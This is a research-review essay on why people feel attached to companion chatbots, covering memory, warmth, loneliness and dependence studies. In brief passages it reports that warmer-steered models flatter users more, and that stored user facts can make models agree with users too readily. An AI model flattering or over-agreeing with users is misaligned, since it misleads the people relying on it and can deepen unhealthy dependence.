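Roberts also believes, Neuroscience News reports, that people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off because they know that little is at stake morally. That may be true of most people, but not of the users in China who tried to rescue their chatbot partners.

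Dependence is easier to reconcile with make-believe, because people can need something even when they know it is a game. Gamblers, for example, usually know the odds and can still become dependent. Fictionalism is therefore less reassuring than it may seem. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, find the comparison with make-believe useful but do not think it settles worries about dependency and delusion.

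*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that treating a chatbot as fiction is psychologically unstable when its makers have designed it to invite sincere belief. Unlike a character in a novel, a companion chatbot can answer when a user asks whether it loves her. If it says yes every night, a user who began by pretending could come to believe it without ever deciding to.

Many users would also reject the word "pretend". Fictionalists can answer that make-believe does not have to be conscious. On this view, somebody who says "you're welcome" to a talking supermarket checkout is pretending by acting as if someone were there, even though she never decided to imagine a cashier.

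This answer makes fictionalism very hard to test. If people can pretend without intending to or noticing, pretending looks almost the same as the mindless habit that Nass and Moon described. Fictionalists who reject users' denials that they are pretending also repeat what CASA researchers did when they discounted the Stanford students' claims that they had not been polite.

### Telling automatic from deliberate engagement

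CASA theorists can be equally sceptical of users who say they were playing along. A user may have warmed to the chatbot automatically and only later described this as a game, because that sounds more sensible. Researchers therefore need measurements that depend less on what users say about themselves.

Reeves associates natural responses with the first seconds of an encounter and with bodily arousal, so one possible test is to record users' heart rate and skin conductance as an affectionate message appears. A reaction within a second or two would be hard to attribute to a decision, though it could still be part of an absorbing fiction, like Clark's shout at the television.

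Researchers could also give users a distracting second task, as Lee did in her flattery experiment. This should weaken closeness if it depends on deliberate imagining, but leave it unchanged or increase it if it depends on habit. The best time for the task is the start of a conversation, because Clark and Fischer hold that people who are already immersed can stay immersed without extra effort.

A more direct test would ask half the users to chat with their companion as usual and the other half to stop playing along and treat every message as the output of a program. If users can choose whether to engage, the second group should be able to feel less warmth. If they still feel comforted, or can resist only with great effort, that would support Reeves and Nass.

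None of these tests would identify users who sincerely believe the chatbot has a mind. To find them, researchers could ask separately about the character and the software, such as whether Jackie is sad *in the conversation* and whether the program literally feels sadness. Someone who is playing along should answer yes only to the first question.

What people will give up may reveal more than either answer. Suppose a company offered, for a fee, to keep a user's companion running after she left the service, although she could never speak to it again. A user who valued only the story or the conversation would have little reason to pay, but one who believed somebody was there might pay for the companion's sake.

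## What memory and adaptation add

A chatbot might ask a user whether her mother is out of hospital because the user mentioned the operation a week earlier. The question may just be a stronger social cue than "How are you?", one that prompts the user to follow the same social rules she would with anyone who seems to care. Or it may draw on a shared history, in which case the relationship is starting to offer something that a warm stranger could not offer at a first meeting. The four explanations first differ on which of these is happening.

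### Adaptation before chatbots had memory

Nass's group was already studying adaptation in the 1990s. In *How "Real" Are Computer Personalities?* (1996), Moon and Nass again paired dominant and submissive people with computers that had a dominant or submissive manner, but this time some computers changed their manner partway through. People were more attracted to a computer that became like them than to one that had been like them all along. Psychologists had seen a similar effect between people, who can value approval more when they feel they have won it.

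The researchers already knew each person's type and had programmed the change of manner, so these computers had not learned anything about their users. The appearance of adapting was enough to make a computer more attractive, which suggests that adaptation works as a cue. But people could only respond to the change by comparing the computer's manner with its earlier one, so they were still reacting to a very short history of sorts.

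Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2012) followed people for much longer in *Personalization in HRI*. Their robot delivered snacks at a workplace to about twenty people, for two months each. It made small talk with all of them, but with half it also mentioned their past snack choices and earlier encounters. Those people developed more rapport with the robot, cooperated with it more and were more engaged during its visits. Friendliness alone can't explain the difference, since the robot was friendly to everyone. However, after weeks of small talk, remarks about a person's snack habits also make better conversation, which may explain part of the effect.

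*The User-In-Context Framework* raises an objection to applying the older research to today's chatbots. The CASA experiments used stateless computers, which followed fixed rules and kept nothing from one session to the next. A chatbot with memory accumulates information about its user. By the 500th conversation, it is noticeably different from what it was at the tenth, partly because of the user's own earlier behaviour.

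The objection describes the machines correctly, but people may still respond to them by the same process. Friends and colleagues also change in response to one another, and social rules such as returning favours developed among people who do. A defender of CASA could argue that stateless computers were the unusual case, and that chatbots with memory are the kind of partner these rules suit. To test whether memory has any further effect, researchers have to compare chatbots that differ in memory and as little else as possible.

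### Trials that switch memory on and off

The largest such comparison comes from the four-week trial that also varied the chatbot's warmth, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 999 British adults talked to a chatbot with memory and 997 to one without, for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the memory group, the software added summaries of earlier conversations to the chatbot's instructions, which included a direction to use them.

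Participants noticed the memory, and when asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, people with the memory version averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health. But on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, it moved their ratings of the chatbot about 3 points towards friend. It also made AI in general seem about 4.5 points more conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on both ratings. Compared with people who had a cold version, people with a warm one rated the chatbot 14.5 points closer to a friend and AI 11 points more conscious.

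The friend-or-tool question comes close to measuring what kind of relationship people thought they had, so the 3-point shift is some evidence for the shared-history reading. But the shift is small, and participants on average still rated the chatbot closer to a tool than a friend.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that focused on memory. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships, on topics such as how to set boundaries, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With one group, the chatbot had summaries of the earlier sessions. With another, it had a profile based on a questionnaire filled in before the study, and with the third it had neither.

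Closeness rose from day to day in all three groups, but memory added almost nothing. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither memory nor profile. The margin of error is about a quarter of a point either way, so the trial would probably have detected a fairly modest effect.

Memory may have led people to disclose more. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages, and the count grew faster in the memory group. Their estimates imply that by the fifth day this group made about half a disclosure more per conversation, when the average was around three. However, participants did not report deeper or more intimate conversations. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference averaged over all five days fell just short of statistical significance. Memory could also raise the count without changing how people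 feel, because a chatbot that asks how things went with someone's sister gives that person more to answer.

The researchers tested for overreliance with a final task in which the AI suggested new uses for a household item, some of them impossible. People who had used the memory version accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that hardly suggests dependence.

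Studies of first impressions have found larger effects. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, asked 43 people, mostly students, to watch two videos of a humanoid robot head called Kim. In one, Kim gave everybody the same general answers, such as a suggestion to order pizza. In the other, it suggested the viewer's favourite comfort food. Viewers rated the second version 0.60 standard deviations more sociable. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 3.91 for warmth, compared with 3.07 for the first version, and 4.09 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.21. Viewers found it no more disturbing. Even so, only 27 of the 43 preferred it overall, a majority that could be due to chance.

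The viewers saw both versions one after the other, which makes a personal remark stand out. In the two long trials, each person used only one chatbot and had nothing to compare it with. *M2HRI* (2026), an experiment with 15 people, also compared robots with and without memory. Memory had a much larger effect on whether people thought the robots were aware of their preferences (d = 3.27) than on how natural the interaction felt (d = 0.80). This is another reason for caution, because people can easily notice that a machine remembers them without their experience changing to the same degree.

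### When memory backfires

Just telling people that a chatbot will remember them can make them less comfortable. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself either as a friendly companion that would remember them or as a friendly stranger that would not. One conversation was about hobbies and tastes, and the other was about loneliness and lost relationships.

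When the first conversation was about loneliness, people were more comfortable with the stranger (5.92 out of 7) than with the companion (5.20). Neither chatbot had an earlier conversation to remember, so the difference must have come from how they introduced themselves. When people talked about hobbies first and loneliness second, their comfort in the second conversation did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, and they enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the companion (5.70) than with the stranger (4.77). One participant said that safe topics such as books and music had made it easier to open up later.

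Human social rules can account for all of this, since people confide in strangers on trains and expect a friendship to start with small things. But one participant with the companion avoided "names or saying anything identifiable", which sounds more like caution about stored data than reserve towards a new friend. The experiment by Cox and colleagues also cannot isolate memory, because the companion promised closeness as well as memory and displayed the previous conversation above the new one.

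People also object when a chatbot appears to know things they never told it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants saw what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. Most were curious, but most also found at least one inference distressing. Average comfort was 4.82 for inferences that were neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. When inferences were surprising, participants objected more to how the system could have made them than to their content.

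The same person may want a chatbot both to remember and to forget. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that when people used a chatbot for emotional support, memory made them feel less protected but made the chatbot seem better at giving support. One participant thought memory made it "feel more authentic and like a live person", while another wanted only to vent and have nothing stored. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants expected memory to bring a sense of closeness and said this often outweighed their privacy worries.

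Memory can also make replies worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both replies, one with access to memories about the person and one without. The researchers chose pairs in which the memories had substantially changed the reply. People preferred the reply with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and had no preference in the rest. When the model was encouraged to include personal details wherever it could, people preferred the reply with memories in only 34.6% of comparisons and the one without in 49.3%.

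These were judgements of single answers, many presumably to practical questions, and someone who wants a general overview may reasonably not want it tailored to her job. A user talking about her day could feel very differently. But the result counts against the idea that each personal detail is another cue that makes people warm to the chatbot.

### A past that users maintain themselves

The trials recruited people who had not sought out a companion, whereas Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied people much more likely to have one. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by or about teenagers, on relationships with chatbots. In their account, three things make such a relationship seem mutual: the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, the two seem to have a shared past, and the chatbot comes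 across as somebody.

Much of the evidence about the shared past comes from failures of memory. One user kept reminding a character of things it then forgot. Others maintained written biographies for their companions, saved prompts, or copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. One thought they could recreate a character on another service, but that it would not feel like the companion they had known.

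That last remark strongly suggests that the history mattered, since a recreated character could offer most of the same cues. Other posts suggest instead that the cues mattered. After a model update, for example, one user wanted back the character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation.

Neither reading, in its simple form, easily explains the users who gave reminders. If closeness depends on an unbroken run of cues, a character that keeps forgetting should soon stop seeming like a friend. If it depends on a past that both sides remember, these users had hardly any such past with the character. Yet they reminded it of what it had forgotten and carried on, much as someone may stay devoted to a parent whose memory is failing. A history can apparently matter to a user even when she is the only one who remembers it. This may also be why closeness grew in the DeepMind trial even when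 the chatbot had no record of earlier days, since the participants still remembered them.

*Private Etymology* (2026) draws a related distinction between retrieving facts about a user and building up content shared by the user and the chatbot. A user's dislike of her manager is a fact about her, while a nickname that she and the chatbot made up for him and still use months later is closer to a shared past. The trials mostly tested memory for facts about the user.

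The Reddit posts can't show how common any of this is, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. They relied on a language model to identify which posts concerned teenagers. They paraphrased published quotations to protect the writers, so details of the wording may not be the users' own.

### Why the effect of memory is hard to isolate

Outside an experiment, people who feel close to a chatbot will usually have told it more, so it will have more to remember. A link between memory and closeness could therefore run in either direction, and one small study suggests it runs in both. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk to InteLLA, a voice agent, for about five minutes a day over ten days. No student used the agent without memory. Students who felt more remembered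 on one day tended to be more comfortable opening up the next. But how remembered they felt also depended on how familiar the agent had seemed before, how much they had enjoyed talking to it and how comfortable they had been opening up.

Sumida and colleagues scored "perceived memory" by averaging ratings of two statements, one that the agent remembered past conversations and another that it understood the student. Feeling understood is part of intimacy, so the score partly measures the intimacy that memory is supposed to explain.

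Random assignment removes much of this difficulty by making the groups alike at the start. After that, talkative participants give the chatbot more to remember, so within the memory group it remembers the most about the people who open up most. Researchers can safely compare whole groups, but they can't assume that the heaviest users in the memory group feel close to the chatbot because it remembers them.

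Memory also changes what the chatbot writes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whether people preferred replies written with memories depended heavily on the model. With ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memories (48.1% against 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without them (59.5% against 30.7%). A trial of memory therefore partly tests how well a particular model uses it. *PersistBench* (2026) examines how stored facts about users can lead models to agree with those users too readily. If users then felt closer to the chatbot, the cause might be flattery, which worked on people in the 1990s even though the computers remembered nothing about them.

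The instruction to personalise can have an effect by itself. After their first conversation, people in both personalised groups of the DeepMind trial were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by more than a third of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know people before they have built rapport. But the memory version had no memories to use on the first day. The researchers note that it already had the instructions about how to personalise, which may explain the difference.

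### A hypothetical test

An experiment to separate the explanations might have 600 volunteers each talk to a chatbot three evenings a week for eight weeks. All the chatbots would run on the same model and be equally warm, and independent readers would confirm that their replies were equally good.

- **True memory:** for 200 people, the chatbot uses what they have told it on earlier evenings.
- **Generic familiarity:** for another 200, it stores nothing but talks as if it knew them, with remarks that would suit almost anyone, such as "You've had a lot on your mind lately. Is it any easier?"
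- **No memory:** for the last 200, it treats every evening as a first meeting.

After four weeks, the researchers tell everyone that a new chatbot has taken over. It has the same manner as the old one and, in the first group, the same notes, so the cues stay the same while the partner changes. Participants rate how close they feel to the chatbot from 0 to 100 just before the change and again a week later. The invented averages below illustrate what each explanation might predict.

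| Explanation | True memory | Generic familiarity | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking social rules | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 50 → 50 |
| Rules learned from machines | 55 → 55 | 45 → 45 | 50 → 50 |
| A bond with one partner | 65 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 45 → 40 |
| Knowing participation | 60 → 55 | 60 → 55 | 50 → 45 |

If applying social rules without thinking is enough to produce intimacy, only the chatbot's cues matter, and a new chatbot that gives the same cues should draw the same response. People who follow rules they learned from using machines have met chatbots that pretend to remember them, so vague familiarity puts them off. They also know that software gets replaced, so they will accept a new version that has the old one's notes.

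If people bond with one particular chatbot, those whose chatbot truly remembers them should feel closest to it and lose the most when it is gone. People who knowingly play along can imagine a shared past themselves, as readers do for a character in a novel, so a chatbot that is only generically familiar works well for them. In that case, replacing the chatbot interrupts the story a little for everyone.

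If people's ratings typically differ from the average by about 25 points, groups of 200 could reliably reveal a gap of about 7 points between them, which is enough to detect the important differences in the table. But the predictions are less firm than their exact numbers make them look. Someone who believes in bonds might think the history is contained in the notes, as the Chinese users who moved their partners to new software seem to have hoped, and so expect no fall at all. Still, a steep fall in the true-memory group alone would be very hard to reconcile with the other three explanations.

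### Cue or shared history?

Nobody has run this whole experiment, but existing studies contain parts of it. In the DeepMind trial, the profile group's chatbot got its personal knowledge from a questionnaire, not from conversations with the user. If a shared past mattered more than being known, the memory group should have felt closer to the chatbot than the profile group did. Average closeness was practically the same, at 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with a profile. The "memories" of the robot in Kim's study also came from a questionnaire, although the robot told viewers that they had "mentioned" their favourite food. Those viewers still found the robot warmer.

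The British trial included something like generic familiarity. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it as more personalised than those with a cold version did, by 13.2 points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalisation may explain why real memory had so little effect.

For new users over a few days or weeks, the evidence slightly favours the view that being remembered is a cue, and a fairly weak one compared with warmth. If being remembered is a sign that somebody cares, it should have made a clear difference in the two big trials. In the DeepMind trial it had no detectable effect on closeness, and in the British trial it moved people only slightly towards seeing the chatbot as a friend. The best way to reconcile this with CASA is to suppose that a warm, attentive reply already supplies most of the cue, so accurate recall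 adds little.

A defender of shared history can fairly answer that these people had little history to share. The longest trial gave them about twenty short conversations, and the researchers limited the topics in both trials. The two readings differ most on what would happen if a familiar partner were taken away and an equally well-informed replacement offered, which no trial has yet tested. Long-term users whose companions changed or disappeared have faced something like that choice. Some copied their old conversations into new software to carry on, which fits either reading. But some of the Chinese users who lost their AI partners decided against this because they believed that even the same data and memories would not bring back the same partner. A theory that treats memory only as a cue does not explain that belief.

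## How feelings toward chatbots change over weeks and months

The four explanations suggest different courses for a user's feelings toward a chatbot between the first conversation and the hundredth. If unthinking social rules are enough to explain her warmth, it should last as long as the chatbot's manner stays the same. If she follows rules learned from machines, her feelings should shift while she finds out what this chatbot is like, and then settle. If she has formed a bond, it should deepen, even after the early excitement has gone. If she is taking part knowingly, she may tire of the chatbot as people tire of a television series, or be sorry when it ends.

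These predictions are easier to compare with the evidence if we separate several feelings that studies often combine. Liking is how pleasant someone finds the chatbot, and wanting to return is the desire for another conversation. The two usually go together, but a smoker may want a cigarette he hardly enjoys. Attachment is an emotional bond beyond liking or wanting to return, and sadness at parting is one sign of it. Dependence means finding it hard to manage without the chatbot or letting it crowd out other things. Loneliness concerns the user's ties to other people rather than to the chatbot, and it may ease for an evening without the user growing fonder of the chatbot.

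### Agents before language models

In 2005 Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard published one of the first long experiments, in which they asked 101 people to use an exercise program every day for a month. Some participants had an animated adviser with social skills meant to build a relationship, while others had one that focused only on the task. After four weeks, people still liked, respected and trusted the sociable adviser more, and were more eager to keep working with it. Friendly cues can therefore continue to affect people's preferences for much longer than a CASA experiment lasts.

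Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011), in *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?*, expected social responses to fade as people got used to a computer. For 40 days, 25 people aged 55 to 68, nearly all women, could log in from home to talk with an animated exercise counsellor for about ten minutes. At the end, the counsellor asked 13 of them aloud how many minutes they had walked the day before, while the other 12 read the question as text. Everyone wore a pedometer, so the researchers knew how far they had actually walked.

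People were more likely to log in after a day when they had walked more, and seemed to put it off when they had walked less. Over the six weeks, this link grew stronger in the group that answered the character's questions and almost disappeared in the group that answered the text questions. Answers to the character also matched the pedometer readings more closely, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.50 for the text.

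The result is in a sense evidence that social responses can grow, and researchers sometimes cite it that way. But Pfeifer and Bickmore did not measure liking, and a stronger effect meant that people stayed away more after lazy days. Someone attached to the counsellor would be more likely to seek it out when things were going badly. The groups also moved in opposite directions, which is surprising because both had the same long conversation with the same character and only the last question differed. With a dozen people in each group, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

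In 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis studied a relationship closer to friendship. According to Heyselaar, people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated the relationship each time. They were enthusiastic at first, but their scores for intimacy and likability fell with every conversation. Heyselaar attributes the decline to the novelty wearing off.

Designers wrote these earlier agents' lines in advance, so a daily user would eventually hear the same ones again and might get bored. Mitsuku, the chatbot in the three-week study, still worked much as ELIZA had. A language model can discuss any subject and, with persistent memory, return to it the next week. People may therefore have lost interest in Mitsuku because of its own limitations rather than those of chatbots in general.

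In contrast to the early evidence of decline, *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a 2022 study by Skjuve and colleagues in which trust and self-disclosure in relationships with AI companions deepened over time. The difference may be due to who took part. People who have chosen a companion and kept it have already passed the point at which bored users leave, whereas people who talk to a chatbot for a study may continue for the payment or course credit. Randomised trials avoid this problem.

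### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The best evidence on how feelings change comes from the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. They varied the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. Warm versions joked, claimed emotions and disclosed things about themselves. In simulated tests, asking the steered model to behave differently hardly changed its manner. A change in participants' feelings over time is therefore unlikely to reflect a change in the chatbot's warmth.

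Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the four weeks, and dropout did not depend on which version they had. The table gives the main results on 100-point scales. "Warm" and "cold" each combine two versions.

| What participants rated | Warm compared with cold, whole month | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 higher | Warm fell 0.17 per session; cold rose 0.19 |
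| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 higher | Fell 1.7 per week, a little faster with warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 higher | Rose 1.9 per week, a little faster with warmth |
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 better | Warm fell 0.12 per session; cold did not clearly change |

In the first session, participants found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold version more engaging, and the warm version's score fell by only about three points in a month. The warm chatbot's early advantage was therefore a poor guide to how people would feel later.

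Liking fell while sadness at parting rose. Kirk and colleagues interpret this through research on addiction, in which people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. They also point out that excitement fades in good human relationships, but the partners usually come to understand each other better. Their participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, so this part of intimacy declined even as sadness at parting, a sign of a bond, increased.

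Most of the increase came in the last week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". For the first three weeks that meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant that the conversations were over for good. People could reasonably have given a higher rating then even if their feelings toward the chatbot had not changed. Some may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant paid routine. Neither explanation accounts for the steeper rise with warmer versions, but that difference was small and only just statistically significant.

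Sadness at parting is also a doubtful measure of wanting. Kirk and colleagues use it both as their main measure of attachment and as a measure of "wanting" when they look for signs of dependence. But a person who misses a friend and a person who craves a drink might report the same level of sadness. Attendance can't distinguish attachment from craving either, because the researchers paid people £12 an hour to come back.

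Using this measure, they sorted participants by whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen. The two moved together more often than apart, with both rising for 45% of people and both falling for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency forming. If changes in liking and wanting were unrelated, about 28% of people would be expected to fall in that last group. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more useful. The researchers estimate that one additional person would show the dependency pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate is one for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics.

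The topic of conversation also had an effect. Half the participants talked about their emotions and personal lives, and the other half debated British policy. The personal group relied on the chatbot more than the policy group did, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. They also felt more comfortable confiding in it, by 4 points at first and 9 later. They liked it more early on, but that difference shrank, and they came to find the chatbot less helpful than the policy group did. Growing reliance on something that seems less and less helpful is closer to what people usually mean by dependence than sadness on the last day is, though reliance here included simply using information from the chatbot.

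### Saying goodbye

After the last survey, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took a little longer, and 44% did. This could be mere politeness, the response that CASA was based on. Kirk and colleagues tested this with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, which implies that about 28% did so after a single session.

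Politeness can explain why some people said goodbye to a machine they had just met, but the two figures suggest that something that develops over a month explains the rest of the goodbyes. People who said goodbye after the month were also much sadder about parting, at 66 points compared with 36. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

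The chatbot's warmth affected goodbyes less than a simple theory of cues would predict. Its effect appeared only after repeated conversations, and even then warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. They may have hoped for a kind word after four weeks and not received one.

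By the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect a month later. The question was about AI in general, so people may have grown more interested in companionable chatbots without becoming attached to the one they used.

Moderately warm versions of the model scored highest on engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship, and the warmest version scored lower. Steering the model toward warmth also made it much more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, so flattery may explain some of the effect. Among 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model was already closest to the moderate level of warmth.

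### Relief from loneliness

Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot lifted people's mood after a conversation but made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health after a month. Research on loneliness shows a similar difference between effects over the next few minutes and effects over the next few weeks.

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to spend 15 minutes a day for a week with a friendly GPT-4 chatbot that had memory. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after each session. A control group only answered the loneliness questions, once a day. In the chatbot group, 314 people completed all seven days, as did 362 in the control group.

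On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six. Loneliness before each session also declined during the week, but it declined at least as fast in the control group, so the daily relief did not add up to a larger decline over the week. The researchers suggest that people may have found it supportive just to be asked every day how they felt.

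More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because a chatbot session took 20 minutes and the control survey took less than two. The people who dropped out may have included those who found the chatbot tedious. This is less of a worry because the results were similar when the researchers included people who had left early.

Participants who answered the same questions before and after a chat may also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. In another experiment the researchers asked only afterwards, and people who had talked to the companion were still less lonely (25.6) than people who had used a bot limited to grammar and sums (36.9). That bot refused all other requests, which could have made people feel worse. A fairer comparison used a general assistant running on the same model. One session with the companion reduced loneliness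 by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the assistant. The difference seems to be mostly because people felt heard by the companion.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a two-week trial of whether repeated relief leads to lasting change. In the trial, 296 first-semester university students texted a chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student chosen at random, or wrote one sentence in a journal each day. Sam's instructions drew on research about what makes relationships supportive. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person ended up less lonely. Those who texted Sam did no better than those who kept a journal.

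These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since a chatbot can ease someone's loneliness for an evening without making her less lonely by the end of term. The human partners also had advantages unrelated to conversation. De Freitas notes that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered conversations from earlier days. A fellow student can also become a friend to have lunch with, so the trial compares a chatbot with the beginning of a possible friendship.

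De Freitas also describes a trial by Guingrich and Graziano, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the researchers found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. An enjoyable daily routine can evidently make people want to return even when it involves no partner.

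### Dependence and time spent with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned people to type or to talk with one of two ChatGPT voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control or gets in the way of other things.

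The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. This second finding has attracted a lot of attention. Because people chose how much to use the chatbot, however, it doesn't show whether long conversations made them lonely and dependent or whether people who were already lonely and inclined to depend on others had longer conversations.

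OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants were less lonely and less sociable at the end of the month. But every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. In the week-long study, loneliness fell even in people who only answered questions about it, and the same may have happened here. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any that developed in the first few days, when a new chatbot is most engaging.

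The companion paper also reports better outcomes with voice than with text, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This does not necessarily contradict Fang and colleagues. Voice may have affected how long people talked, and adjusting for that time would then lose part of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

### A year of use

Trials of a few weeks give a bond little time to form, while the year-long studies last long enough but rely on people's own choices about using chatbots. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in 12 months, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

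The answer depended on how they measured loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to report more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on isolation were small and of similar size in both directions. He compared chatbots to "social junk food" but advised against calling this a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be driving both their isolation and their chatbot use.

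Folk and Dunn tracked how people's lives were going and how much they used chatbots, but not how they felt about the chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to addressing this in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to many different characters, and 439 of them responded again about a year later.

Of those 439 people, 108 had stopped. Among the 331 who continued, the relationship had changed little. The share whose descriptions fitted the category of supportive companion rose from 40.2% to 42.3%, while the share describing a tool or assistant fell from 43.8% to 40.5%. The share describing a romantic partner stayed between 3% and 4%. By a broader count, 217 descriptions included companionship, up from 173. More people described several kinds of use the second time, which may explain part of the increase.

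Habit predicted continued chatbot use better than closeness did. People for whom chatbots were a bigger part of their daily routine at the start were more likely to still be using one a year later, and they also used it more for companionship and confided in it more. Neither using it mainly for companionship nor confiding in it a lot made people detectably more likely to continue. If bonds kept people coming back, those who confided most should have been the most likely to continue, though confiding in a character may be a poor sign of a bond with it.

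Continued heavy use was very weakly associated with lower well-being, mostly among people who spent less time with others in person. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average at the start would be only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation worse off a year later through continued use. Because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, they cannot tell whether chatbots had displaced friends or filled an existing gap.

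Dropout matters more in this study than in the trials, because 63% of the original sample did not return. Most of them had left the website the researchers recruited from. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so the second survey underrepresents both groups. The researchers could correct only for differences they had measured.

The study also probably missed many users whose interest faded in the first weeks, as it did with Mitsuku, because participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month. Half had used it for over a year. Participants had also talked to at least three different chatbots, and the surveys did not ask whether they had kept talking to the same one, so someone who moved to a new character every month would look as devoted as someone who stayed with the first.

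### What the trajectories imply for the four explanations

Social rules that people apply without thinking explain single sessions well. In the week-long study, loneliness fell by a similar amount after each conversation from the second day onwards, as we would expect if the same cues triggered the same response every time. The rules explain changes across sessions less well. The British researchers kept the chatbot's manner constant, but the warm version still became slightly less engaging, while a cold version with few social cues became more engaging. The warm version was still more engaging than the cold one after twenty sessions, which is enough to reject the idea that social responses are only a novelty, but not to show that they stay level.

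Feelings toward the warm and cold versions converged, which is easier to explain if people learn rules for machines. The warm chatbot exceeded their initial expectations and the cold one fell short, and they adjusted those expectations as they found out what each was like. They had also settled on seeing the chatbot as a tool or a friend by the end of the first week. But learning rules about chatbots doesn't explain why people were sadder to lose one in the fourth week than to pause in the second, especially since they had known from the start when the study would end.

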